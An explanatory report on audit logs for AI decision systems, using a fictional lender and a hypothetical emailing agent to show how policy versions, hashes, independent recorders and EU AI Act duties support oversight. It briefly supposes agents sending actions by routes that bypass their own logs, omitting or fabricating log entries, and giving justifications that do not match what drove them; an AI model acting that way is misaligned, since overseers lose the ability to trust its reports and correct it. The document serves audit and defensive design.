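# Audit Logs for Policy Versions and AI Decisions, and Explaining Decisions Made by Opaque Models

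## What an audit log is for, and what it cannot tell

An audit log is a chronological record of what a system did and what people did to it. Organisations keep audit logs so that someone who was not there, such as an auditor, a regulator, a court or a customer with a complaint, can work out what happened without relying on anyone's memory. Banks log payments, hospitals log who opened a patient's file, and software firms log who changed which line of code.

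AI systems make audit logs more necessary, because a model may score thousands of loan applicants in a day and no employee remembers any of them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that when something goes wrong with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, the organisation often cannot reconstruct which version was live, who approved its release or why someone changed it. Much of that information exists, but it is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The paper proposes a single trail that links technical facts (the model, its data, its settings) to human acts such as approvals and waivers.

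The idea of an audit log is much older than AI. Accountants kept trails so that a reader could trace a total in the ledger to the transactions behind it. Computer logs serve the same purpose, but an intruder who takes over a machine can usually edit its log too. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) offered a defence for that situation that needs little computation. From 2013 the web acquired public logs under a scheme called Certificate Transparency. The bodies that vouch for the identity of websites record the certificates they issue in logs that anyone can inspect, so that wrongly issued ones can be discovered. Since 2025 much of the new work has concerned AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things such as send emails, query databases or make payments.

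Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), this duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include scoring people's creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Zhao also points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle any particular claim about a system.

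### A lender and one applicant

A fictional lender decides applications for personal loans under a policy called LEND-7. A policy here means all the rules and settings that determine the outcome of a case, including thresholds, prompts, the version of any model and the tools a system may use. A policy version is one exact state of those rules and settings, in force for a stated period. Version 14 of LEND-7 relies on a default-risk score between 0 and 1 from a supplier's model that nobody at the lender can read. A higher score means a greater risk that the applicant will fail to repay.

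The lender also runs an AI tuner, a separate system that analyzes results and proposes better settings. The tuner proposes version 15, which raises the approval limit from 0.20 to 0.24 and changes nothing else.

| Score | Version 14 | Version 15 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.20 to just under 0.24 | Refer to a person | Approve |
| 0.24 to 0.35 | Refer to a person | Refer to a person |
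| Above 0.35 | Decline | Decline |

A woman applies on 12 May 2026, while version 14 is in force, and the model returns 0.22. Version 14 sends her case to a loan officer, who declines it and types "income too irregular" into the system. Eight days later, the tuner proposes version 15, under which the lender would have approved her without involving an officer. She hears about this and complains.

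### Which rule, what decision, and why

Whoever investigates her complaint must find out which rule was in force, what the lender decided under it, and why. With a decent log, the investigator can establish each of the first two in a minute. The log records that version 14 applied on 12 May, with limits of 0.20 and 0.35, and that her application scored 0.22, was referred, and was refused by a named officer.

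"Why" can mean several questions, and a log helps with some more than others. A log can record why the system referred her when it approves other people: 0.22 lies between 0.20 and 0.35. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a design for controlling agents while they run, in which each record includes the policy clauses that produced the decision, so that an auditor can trace a contested outcome to the clause responsible. An applicant who thinks the cut-off is unfair then at least knows which cut-off to dispute.

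But the log doesn't show why the score was 0.22 and not 0.19. It holds the inputs and the score, but not what happened inside the model to connect them. It also doesn't show why the officer declined. It holds only his stated reason, "income too irregular". A stated reason is the reason someone gives for a decision, whether or not it produced the decision. The entry would look the same whether the officer weighed her income with care or glanced at the score, went along with it and typed something plausible.

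Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the audit trails they propose give "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". An auditor can verify that events occurred in a certain order, but the order does not establish that one event caused another. In one scenario they use to show what audit trails are good for, a bank's chatbot answers mortgage questions. A customer follows its guidance and then learns from the underwriters that the recommended product does not suit her income and risk profile. With an audit trail, the bank can establish which version of the model was serving customers that day, which prompt templates and settings were active, and who approved the deployment on what conditions. To find out why this customer got bad advice, the bank still has to analyse logs and interview staff.

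Knowing the rule and the decision still lets an investigator rule out some explanations, such as a setting that someone changed without approval or a version that went live too early, and this is enough to settle some complaints. The order of events can also suggest causes. In a second scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a hospital group notices delays in following up abnormal test results among patients whose notes an AI assistant had drafted. Reviewers with a good audit trail can look up when the assistant's prompts last changed. If the delays began the week after, the change is a possible cause, though the reviewers still need to read the charts.

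Like a model's workings, people's motives cannot be recovered from an audit log. Zhao describes a hypothetical firm that claims "a person approves every external email". The firm's agent emails an attachment to a press address after someone clicks a confirmation in the chat window. The mail gateway has a record of the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no record covering it. If the server's log is complete, an auditor can conclude that the email broke the firm's policy. According to Zhao, the auditor could not learn what the person who clicked understood or intended, even with every record.

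A log can establish which rule applied and what was decided only if it records the necessary fields. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if checking a rule requires a field that no relevant record contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the system complied, however many events it holds. Suppose the lender logged scores and outcomes but not the policy version. The entry "0.22, referred" would be correct under version 14 and wrong under version 15, and an investigator could not tell which version applied.

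Nian and colleagues organise their framework around five questions for an auditor: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The five don't include why the model produced one output rather than another. The framework records actions and expressly excludes the model's internal states. That seems a sensible boundary for a logging framework, but a system could fully meet this standard of auditability without answering the woman's question about her score.

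### Deciding a case and changing the rule

The lender's two AI systems do different jobs. The scoring model helps decide cases, and each decided case gets an entry called a decision record. The tuner works on the policy, and each policy change gets a change record with its reason, evidence and approval. Nothing technical prevents an agent with permission to edit settings from both deciding cases and rewriting the thresholds. An organisation has an obvious motive to allow this, since software can go through thousands of outcomes far faster than a credit committee.

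Errors in the two kinds of work affect different numbers of applicants. If the model misjudges one applicant, the error affects only that person, but if 0.24 is a bad limit, the lender mishandles applications with scores from 0.20 up to 0.24 for as long as version 15 is in force. The decision records would show that the system applied the rule, so an auditor who samples individual cases for compliance would find nothing wrong.

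*Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), a paper on agents in business workflows, makes a similar distinction. Decision provenance, as the paper calls it, identifies the authority and accepted facts that governed an action, as distinct from material the agent merely retrieved. Change provenance records which earlier decisions depend on an authority or fact that has since been replaced. If a lender withdraws version 15 after a month, these records can help it find and review the approvals that relied on the new limit, without reopening every loan it made that month.

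The reason for a policy change is also usually easier to learn than the reason for a model's score. The score may have no reason in words behind it, but a policy change normally does, because someone or something proposed it and someone had to be persuaded. The lender can recover that reason later if it writes it down at the time, along with whatever the approver saw. However, the tuner's written justification may not match what drove its proposal, and the officer's typed remark has the same problem.

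### What "immutable" means

People often describe audit logs as "immutable", by which they normally mean tamper-evident: a later alteration can be detected, though not necessarily prevented. Ojewale and colleagues, for instance, list immutability among the properties of an audit trail and define it as entries being "tamper evident or read only". Hardly any stored data is immutable in the literal sense that nobody can alter it, since whoever controls the disk can wipe it.

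The US standards agency NIST made this correction in *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018). The public draft called blockchains, which are ledgers shared by many computers, "immutable" and claimed that no transaction could be changed once published. The final version replaced "immutable" with "tamper evident and tamper resistant". A NIST paper for a blockchain workshop (2026) still uses both terms.

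Immutability can also refer to the practice of never correcting a record in place. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, a correction is a new record that refers back to the old one. If the loan officer finds that he typed the wrong reason, his original words stay and his amendment follows them.

A tamper-evident log can still omit events and contain false entries. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, claim to protect the entries a machine wrote before an attacker took control of it, but the attacker can write anything after that. Most designs link entries with cryptographic fingerprints, so that altering one breaks the links after it, but these links cannot reveal an event that was never logged. Zhao therefore separates integrity, meaning that the entries are unaltered, from completeness, meaning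 that every event has an entry, and wants completeness tested against a record that the agent does not write. Tamper evidence also cannot show that an entry is true, since the log will preserve "income too irregular" whether or not it was the officer's reason.

Even this weaker property is rare in agent auditing, although it has recently attracted much attention there. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

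### Three sources of opacity

The model that produced the 0.22 is opaque, meaning that the people who must account for that number cannot follow how the model got from input to output. This can happen for three different reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

The simplest source of opacity is a supplier's secrecy. The lender sends in an application and gets back a number, and the supplier may know how that number was produced. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls this proprietary opacity and cites Frank Pasquale's work on finance and search engines, where operators chose concealment. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, examine the two usual justifications, trade secrets and the fear that applicants will "game" the system to win approvals they don't merit. They accept that either can be genuine, but argue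 that courts and regulators shouldn't accept them without scrutiny, because the secrecy that keeps out competitors and cheats also conceals error and bias. They propose disclosing in stages. A company can publish its error rates, and how the errors are distributed across social groups, without helping a rival or a cheat. A suspicious pattern would then oblige the company to explain itself or reveal more.

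Disclosure can overcome secrecy, but it may not overcome complexity. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that even if the supplier hands over everything, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), this may not reveal the causal path to a specific output. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in a 2016 typology summarised in *Data over dialogue* (2025), attributed the problem to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the way human beings reason. Burrell distinguished this from technical illiteracy, where an explanation exists but the user lacks the training to follow it, which a lender can fix by hiring someone with that training.

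Cofone and Strandburg think that people often overstate technical opacity, since a developer can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable model. This is mostly compatible with the argument about weights, because such disclosure serves a different purpose. The public can use training data, design choices and error rates to judge whether a model is any good, but the woman who scored 0.22 could read all of that without learning what she wanted to know about her own score.

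The remaining source is newer and specific to language models. Many of them write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some providers withhold that text from customers or share only a summary. If the lender's tuner is such a model, the change record for version 15 might contain the proposal and a paragraph of justification, while the reasoning text stays on the provider's servers. This resembles a supplier's secrecy, but the hidden text concerns a single proposal, and the provider need not keep it for long. A regulator could order a supplier to disclose its scoring model years later but could not recover reasoning text that the provider had deleted, so the lender has to secure access before the tuner runs. Even the complete text would count only as a stated reason until someone had tested whether it was faithful, meaning that it named what actually produced the proposal.

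## Choosing what to record

A lender can log every event its systems produce and still lack the one field an auditor needs. It works better to begin with the claims people will make about the system, such as "a loan officer decides every borderline application", and ask which records would show each claim to be true or false. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable if whoever makes it has specified four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

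- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to check it, which an auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule, which sets out what the records must show for each verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so no amount of logging could show whether it is true. The definition adapts a practice from accounting. Before auditors agree to vouch for a statement, they ask whether suitable criteria exist for judging it and whether they can get the evidence.

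Many claims have the form "every action of this kind complied with that policy". An audit can find such a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied. It is contradicted if the evidence establishes even one violation. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. An undecidable verdict can be useful to an operator because it identifies what to log next time.

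Some violations are omissions, such as failing to get an approval. To establish one, the auditor also has to know that the log that should hold the approval is complete for the period. Otherwise, someone may have given the approval but the entry was lost.

### The March emails

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with the firm whose document agent emailed an attachment to a press address. They invented the case for teaching and ran no agent. The firm's statement that "a person approves every external email" doesn't specify a policy version, period or records, so the researchers rewrite it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7.

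P-7 requires each such email to fall within a grant, a permission that the firm's authorization server issues. The grant must name the recipient and include the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the attachment's data that changes if the attachment is altered. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends anything.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's original statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve several documents for one recipient together. A client who read the original would probably have expected more.

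The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs every delivery and independently computes each attachment's hash. How much an auditor can conclude depends on which of these records survive and whether they agree.

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent's configuration only: it may email any domain, and it has an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration holds no record of what the agent sent |
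| Email tx-19: the server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and hash | This email complied |
| Email tx-23: the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, the gateway logged delivery, and a complete server log holds no matching grant | This email violated P-7, which contradicts the claim for the whole month |
| Email tx-31: the agent's entry names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email is undecidable |
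| A fourth email in the gateway's log, where the agent's log has three | This email is undecidable until another record shows who sent it |

The firm lost the server log for tx-31 in a storage migration. The agent's entry also lacked a correlation identifier, a label that several systems attach to the same event so that an auditor can match their entries. No surviving record contains the grant that P-7 requires, but Zhao and colleagues consider it an error to report a violation, because a person may well have approved the email. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

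The fourth email poses a different problem because the agent's log has no entry for it, even though the log passes its cryptographic checks. The agent may have sent the email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Zhao and colleagues suggest having the gateway record which client program sent each message, which would help distinguish these cases.

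### Approval and authorisation

The verdict on tx-23 depends on the difference between approval and authorisation. The confirmation in the chat window shows that someone using a certain account clicked a button, and the only evidence of the click comes from the agent's own interface. An authorisation grant comes from a separate server, exists before the email is sent, and names the recipient and the file. Zhao and colleagues draw on AIMS, an unfinished specification for agent identity, which states that local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

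Zhao and colleagues are sceptical of making a person confirm every action. Constant prompts may encourage automation bias, the tendency to go along with whatever a machine proposes, and an auditor can check one grant of permission for a defined batch of emails just as well.

In the working draft *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, independent researcher Brömme (2026) lists what an auditor must be able to verify separately before a recorded approval counts as evidence. The list includes the approver's identity and role, the scope of their authority, when it was valid, and which version of the policy applied. A record that meets these requirements still does not establish that the approval was wise.

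The same distinction applies to the loan officer. An entry reading "declined by officer L-031" shows that someone refused the application from that officer's account. To show that the lender had authorised the officer to refuse it, an auditor needs a record from the permissions system covering loans of that size on that date.

### One decision record, field by field

The lender could make its claim about borderline cases auditable by stating that, between 1 and 15 May 2026, an authorised loan officer decided every application that scored from 0.20 to 0.35 under LEND-7 version 14. The decision records must contain whatever an auditor would need to test that claim. Zhao and colleagues could settle tx-19 because separate records agreed on the recipient, the file and the grant, and their times were in the right order. The lender needs equivalents of all these, plus fields for the score and the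 rule applied to it.

A filled decision record for the woman who scored 0.22 might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | D-20260512-0417 | Which entry is this? |
| Case | Application A-88213, €9,000 over 36 months | Which case did the lender decide? |
| Inputs | Hash of the values sent to the model; location of the stored copy | What information did the model receive? |
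| Model and configuration | Supplier's model, release 6.3; hash of the settings file | What produced the score? |
| Output | 0.22 | What did the model return? |
| Policy version | LEND-7, version 14 | Which rules were in force? |
| Clause applied | Score from 0.20 to 0.35: refer to a person | Why did the system refer her and not approve her? |
| Action and arguments | Refer A-88213 to the personal-loans queue | What did the system do, and with what? |
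| Human decision | Officer L-031 declined; stated reason "income too irregular" | Who decided, and what reason did they give? |
| Authorisation | Permission G-2207 from the identity service: L-031 may decide personal loans up to €15,000 | Had the lender given this person the authority? |
| Times (UTC) | 12 May 2026: scored 10:14:07, referred 10:14:08, declined 15:32:40 | In what order did things happen? |
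| Links | Supplier's request S-5519034; refusal letter R-30771 | Which other records should match this one? |
| Recorder | The lender's decision service | Which system wrote this entry? |

The inputs are the hardest field to get right. A hash of them keeps the applicant's personal details out of the log and still lets an auditor confirm that a stored copy is the one the model received. But nobody can recover the inputs from the hash if the lender loses that copy, so the record also needs the copy's location. Ojewale and colleagues propose the same arrangement for live systems, with an audit trail that contains hashes, redacted summaries, and pointers to fuller logs kept under stricter access controls.

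"Model and configuration" includes a model's settings as well as its name, because the same model can behave differently under different settings. For a language model, the configuration includes the prompt template, the text-generation settings and the tools it can use. Ojewale and colleagues ask for enough detail to understand the context of the system's behaviour and to tell when a configuration change could plausibly explain a change in outcomes, but not for every low-level setting. Zhao and colleagues add the controls around the model, such as the approval gate. A firm that claims "the deployed agent is the one we documented" should be able to match identifiers for the model, its tools and these controls against the versions in force.

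LEND-7 is simple enough that an auditor could work out the clause from the score and the version number, provided that "version 14" refers to one exact set of rules. Most credit policies are more complex. A limit on loan size might send a case to an officer even though the score passes, so a referral could come from either rule. If the lender records the clause, an auditor can tell which rule applied.

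An action's arguments are the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a loan. Log formats can easily omit them. According to Zhao and colleagues, the minimum audit fields in AIMS include the action the agent requested but not its arguments. A log in that form could show that the agent emailed a document but not who received it, which is what rule P-7 covers.

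The times in the record come from the lender's own clock, which can be wrong. Brömme therefore keeps the lender's stated time for an event separate from outside evidence of when its record existed. That evidence shows only that the record existed by a certain date, and the event could have happened much earlier.

### Three proposed formats

Several groups have proposed standard formats for such records. Ojewale and colleagues define a short core schema that every event in an AI system's life would share. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* defines an evidence record for each action an agent attempts. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* (2026) gives the most detailed format, with separate rules for tool calls, decisions, delegations and errors.

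| What to record | Ojewale and colleagues | Five-plane architecture | Sharif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | No core field | No separate component | Optional hash |
| Model | Identifier | No separate component | Optional identifier |
| Policy | No core field | Clauses applied | Optional reference, for decisions |
| Result | Free-form details | Decision, and whether each control carried it out | Required outcome; optional hash of the output |
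| Arguments | Free-form details | No separate component | Required hash, for tool calls |
| Human role | Separate approval entry | Full chain of delegated authority | Optional note of an override; separate entry for referral to a person |
| Time | Timestamp | No separate component | Timestamp, and whether the entry came before, during or after the action |
| Links | Shared identifiers | Correlation identifiers | Previous entry and session |

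All three would need additions to produce the lender's record. Ojewale and colleagues' core schema suits the history of a model better than that of a case, because it has identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, but only one open field for everything else. Their approval entries are more detailed, with an owner, a rationale, a scope and any conditions. Ojewale and colleagues expect individual sectors to add "profiles" of further required fields, and a lender's profile could require the policy version and clause.

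The five-plane record is strongest on authority. If a manager delegates a task to one agent, which passes part of it to another, the record keeps the whole chain and the limits imposed at each step. It also lists the policy clauses behind the decision. The paper claims that re-evaluating the recorded authority, action and clauses will reproduce the decision. However, the decision also depends on what has already happened in the session, and the record has no component for that. When the system blocks an email because the agent read confidential files ten minutes earlier, an auditor would have to reconstruct that history from linked records, if they still exist.

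Sharif's format requires twelve fields in every entry, but neither the model nor the policy is among them. An organisation could follow the format exactly and still produce a log that doesn't show whether the system complied. Brömme's minimal event record includes the policy's identifier and version, so it is a better starting point for the lender in this respect. Brömme also argues that different kinds of record need only a small common set of fields with extensions, not one universal schema.

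Sharif's most useful contribution is a set of rules about when to write log entries. If an agent decides to refuse an action or refer it to a person, the recorder must write the entry before anything happens. High-risk systems need two entries for every action that changes something outside them, one for the authorisation and one for the result. An entry written afterwards cannot show that any check came first. One weakness is that the recorder itself supplies the label "before". A false label breaks the rules of the format, but an auditor cannot detect it from the label alone. A timestamp from an outside authority would help, but the format makes it optional.

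Sharif also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and keeps the arguments of tool calls only as hashes. This is good for privacy, but it means an auditor could not read the recipient and file for tx-23 from the log entry. The auditor could only check whether a suspected recipient and file matched the hash. To recover the original values, the organisation would need another system that stored them.

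All of these are proposals. Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library to show that their design is feasible. The five-plane paper includes a working version of its decision engine but leaves a full test on live agents to others. Sharif's document is an Internet-Draft, a working document in the process that produces internet standards, and it expires on 19 February 2027. The requirements it marks "MUST" apply only to people who choose to implement it.

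### Finding the entries that are missing

No choice of fields can reveal an event that nobody logged. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two versions of March. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with valid grants. In the other, it sends the same two, then sends a third without a grant and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both versions, so an auditor who reads only that log must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the version with the third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the version without it, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

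In general, a claim of full compliance cannot be rated "supported" if a violation could have occurred without changing any independent record. Signatures and hash chains protect the entries in a log, but they don't change this. Such a claim is therefore much easier to contradict than to support. One email with no grant in a complete grant log contradicts the March claim, while supporting it requires evidence about every email.

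The proofs assume that the independent system accurately records whatever passes through it and that the audited party cannot alter its records. A real gateway can violate both assumptions. Still, some experimental evidence supports independent recording. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Dai and co-authors, who injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

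The practical remedy is to reconcile the log with a record that someone else keeps. The lender could use its supplier's record, since the supplier presumably counts requests for scores in order to bill for them. Suppose the supplier's list for May has 1,204 requests and the lender has matching decision records for 1,201 of them. The other three may be tests, repeated requests after a time-out, or applications that somebody decided without logging the decision.

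The lender should also check its decision records for any with no matching request, because these could be invented entries or scores reused from an earlier application. Comparing totals is not enough, because three missing records and three invented ones would cancel out.

Brömme gives a simple measure of coverage:

C = M / N

N is the number of entries that should exist, and M is the number of those that do exist and have been validated. In the lender's case, coverage, C, is 1,201 divided by 1,204, or about 99.75 per cent. N must come from outside the log. If the lender counted the expected entries from its own decision records, N would also omit the three missing entries, and coverage would always look perfect.

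Even 100 per cent coverage would not prove that the log is complete, because each independent record covers only the events that reach it. If an officer turns someone away without requesting a score, neither the supplier nor the decision service has a record of it. The lender could compare its log with the forms submitted on its website, which would catch some of these cases but not a refusal by telephone.

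For the same reason, the five-plane paper's phrase "complete by construction" holds only in a narrow sense. Its design produces one record for every decision the architecture makes, but an agent that bypasses the architecture leaves no record there. The paper is more helpful on gaps. It requires a log to distinguish "this record is missing" from "no action occurred here", and an auditor can use its correlation identifiers to see that a record should exist even when it is unavailable. In tests on a thousand synthetic workflows, the method for reconstructing events from partial records never excluded an action that had taken place.

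Zhao and colleagues suggest that official guidance could ask each organisation deploying an agent to name a second recorder for every class of consequential action and to reconcile the two records routinely. The second record should hold only the fields that the decision rule needs, because otherwise the lender would have two full copies of every applicant's details to protect. Sharif is more lenient, allowing an agent with weak proof of identity to write its own log and recommending, but not requiring, an independent recorder for better-verified agents.

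### What the law requires

European law requires much less than any of these proposals. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to log events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and letting the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

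Article 12 sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as systems that recognise faces in a crowd. Those systems must be able to log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Article has no such list for credit scoring. It does not mention policy versions, clauses, scores or approvals, or require anyone outside the operator to keep a second record. A lender could meet Article 12 with a log that could not be used to settle most of the claims in this section.

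Vendors and drafters sometimes make the law sound more specific than it is. Sharif's draft states that Article 12(2) requires logging to conform to recognised standards or common specifications, but Article 12(2) contains no such requirement. The draft also states that the duty takes effect in August 2026, but an amendment passed in July had already changed that date.

The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), set the present starting dates of December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date applies to the lender, since the National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses whose deadline moved from 2 August 2026. The Official Journal published the amendment on 24 July 2026 as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

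The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that companies put on the market or into service before the new date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The lender's scoring model was already in use in May 2026, so it might stay outside the logging duty for years. It isn't obvious whether moving a threshold from 0.20 to 0.24 would count as a significant change in design. A lender will need a good record of its changes to argue that none of them was significant.

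Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text. The article has a separate paragraph for providers that are financial institutions already subject to EU rules on internal governance.

Technical standards might eventually supply the missing list of fields. The amendment's preamble lists delays in preparing standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Two standards on logging are close to completion. According to Zhao and colleagues, the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, has been at its current final-draft stage since 28 August 2026, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September. Zhao and colleagues could not read either text, so it is not yet clear whether the standards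 specify which records settle which claims. Sharif's draft already lists a mapping to ISO/IEC 24970 but describes it as a standard on "AI system lifecycle processes", although the standard's title refers to AI system logging.

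## Recording policy versions and tying each decision to one

The lender's decision record for 12 May lists "LEND-7, version 14" as the policy. An auditor can rely on that entry only if version 14 had exactly one definition that day and the lender can still produce it. This is difficult because much of what determines a decision is outside the file that people think of as the policy.

### What belongs in one version

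A policy version should cover everything the organisation controls that could change the outcome for the same applicant. If the lender also used a language model to read payslips and work out each applicant's income, a version of LEND-7 would need several more components.

| Component | A change that could alter a decision by itself |
|---|---|
| Rule text | The lender adds a rule that refers every loan above €12,000 |
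| Thresholds | The approval limit rises from 0.20 to 0.24 |
| Model identifier and settings | The lender moves from release 6.3 of the supplier's model to 6.4 |
| Prompts | A new sentence tells the language model to ignore overtime pay |
| Tool definitions | The currency converter switches from daily to monthly rates |
| Retrieval sources (documents the model looks things up in) | Someone replaces the table of regional living costs |
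| Guardrails (automatic checks on inputs and outputs) | A filter starts rejecting handwritten payslips |
| Evaluator (the program that applies the rules) | A new build declines a score of exactly 0.35 |

It is easy to forget to record the evaluator, the software that applies the policies and produces the verdict. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI agents that coordinate clinical care, logs the identifiers and versions of the policies applied in each ledger entry, along with a hash of the software build that produced the verdict. An auditor can then reconstruct the decision with that build rather than a later one. ClinGuard also hashes the information retrieved for each decision. This suits sources that change by the hour, because the policy version identifies the source and the decision record identifies what was retrieved from it.

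The lender can list each component and its hash in a short file called a manifest. The manifest's hash then identifies the whole version. If anyone edits a prompt, the prompt's hash changes, which changes the manifest and therefore the manifest's hash.

### Labels and hashes

A version number is an assigned label, so an engineer can correct a threshold in the file for version 14 without changing the number. Two different policies then share a name. Brömme's sample approval record has this weakness, since it identifies its policy only as "AI-GOV-07@v1.3". *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) instead derives a rule set's identity from its content, "rather than relying on mutable labels".

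Anyone with a copy of the source can recompute its hash and compare it with the one in the log. With a sound hash function such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. The label is still worth keeping because a credit committee needs an easier way to refer to a version than "9c41…".

As with an applicant's inputs, a hash can't replace a stored copy of the policy. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a protocol for evidence about individual AI decisions, distinguishes naming the basis of a decision from keeping the exact historical policy. Its core format allows a hash of policy evidence but doesn't require a snapshot from which the old policy could be applied again. The lender therefore needs an archive where it can look up every version by its hash.

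### Two equivalent files that hash differently

These two files set the same limits:

```json
{"policy": "LEND-7", "approve_below": 0.20, "decline_above": 0.35}
```

```json
{
  "decline_above": 0.35,
  "approve_below": 0.2,
  "policy": "LEND-7"
}
```

If a text editor only rearranges the lines of a policy file, a program would still read the same settings from it, but the file's SHA-256 hash would change. An auditor comparing hashes would then suspect a change of policy.

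The usual remedy is canonical encoding, which means converting the data to one agreed form before hashing it. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, specify such a form for JSON, the data format used in the example. Their rules remove the whitespace between elements, sort the names at every level, write each number in a fixed way (4.50 becomes 4.5) and encode the text as UTF-8. Both files above become this line, and so get the same hash:

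```json
{"approve_below":0.2,"decline_above":0.35,"policy":"LEND-7"}
```

RFC 8785 is an informational document, not an internet standard, but both AIREP and *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) use it.

The rules do not change the order of lists, which is essential for policies. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a tool that checks the actions of coding agents against an ordered list of rules and applies the first one that matches. Swapping two of these rules can turn a refusal into a permission, so it should change the hash.

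A file might contain "approve_below" twice, once with 0.20 and once with 0.24. Some programs keep the first value and others the last, and a hash computed after reading the file would hide the conflict. RFC 8785 forbids duplicate names, and Abak requires software to reject them before it parses the file. Unicode also allows an accented letter to be stored in more than one way, and RFC 8785 deliberately preserves these differences, so two prompts that look identical on screen can hash differently and cause a false alarm.

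Simplifying the data too much before hashing is more dangerous, because it hides real differences. Zhou gave CATP's adapter for the coding agent Codex two commands, one with the single argument "a b" and the other with the separate arguments "a" and "b". When run directly, the first printed "a b" and the second printed "ab". But the adapter joined the arguments with spaces before hashing, so both commands became the same text and got the same hash. Zhou used synthetic inputs and didn't show that anyone could exploit the flaw in practice.

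### From the source to the decision record

Computing the right hash is of little use if the system then decides the case with a different file. A reliable procedure has four steps:

1. Load the policy source and hold its bytes in memory.
2. Compute the hash of those bytes.
3. Evaluate the application with the same bytes.
4. Write the hash into the decision record before acting on the decision.

If the lender's decision service reads the policy file to decide a case and a separate logging program hashes the file two seconds later, someone could replace the file in between. The record would then contain a valid hash of a policy the service did not use.

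Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, closes this gap in a research prototype called RuntimeGuard-AI V2. The prototype packages the policy source with a descriptor containing an identifier, a version and the source's SHA-256 hash. The evaluator runs on those same source bytes, so a calling program can't attach the descriptor of version 15 to the logic of version 14. Beshane says this prevents mislabelling only while the software itself is trustworthy. Someone who replaces the evaluator can make it write any hash. ClinGuard's hash of the software build helps only if something other than the evaluator computes it.

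Certificates and reports produced after a decision need the same care. CATP copies the policy hash from the original log entry into its signed receipts and never recomputes it from the current policy file. In Zhou's tests, the tool rejected attempts to issue or verify a receipt against a swapped policy file.

Fields copied from the log entry into a receipt need checking too. Zhou prepared 13 receipts and supporting files, some with deliberate contradictions, and signed them all with a valid key. At first the verifier gave the right answer for only eight. It accepted receipts in which the decision, tool, reason, matched rule or timestamp disagreed with the log entry, because it did not compare those fields. After Zhou added the comparisons, it handled all 13 correctly.

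### Bundle revisions in Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent is a widely used program that makes decisions for other software, such as whether a user may read a file. It loads its rules and data as a package called a bundle. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes the log entry for each decision. The entry includes a decision identifier, the input, the result, a timestamp, labels that identify the server, and the bundle's revision "at the time of evaluation". In the sample entry, someone requests the page "/salary/bob" and the result is "true". The entry can also list the rules that were successfully evaluated, if those rules have identifiers.

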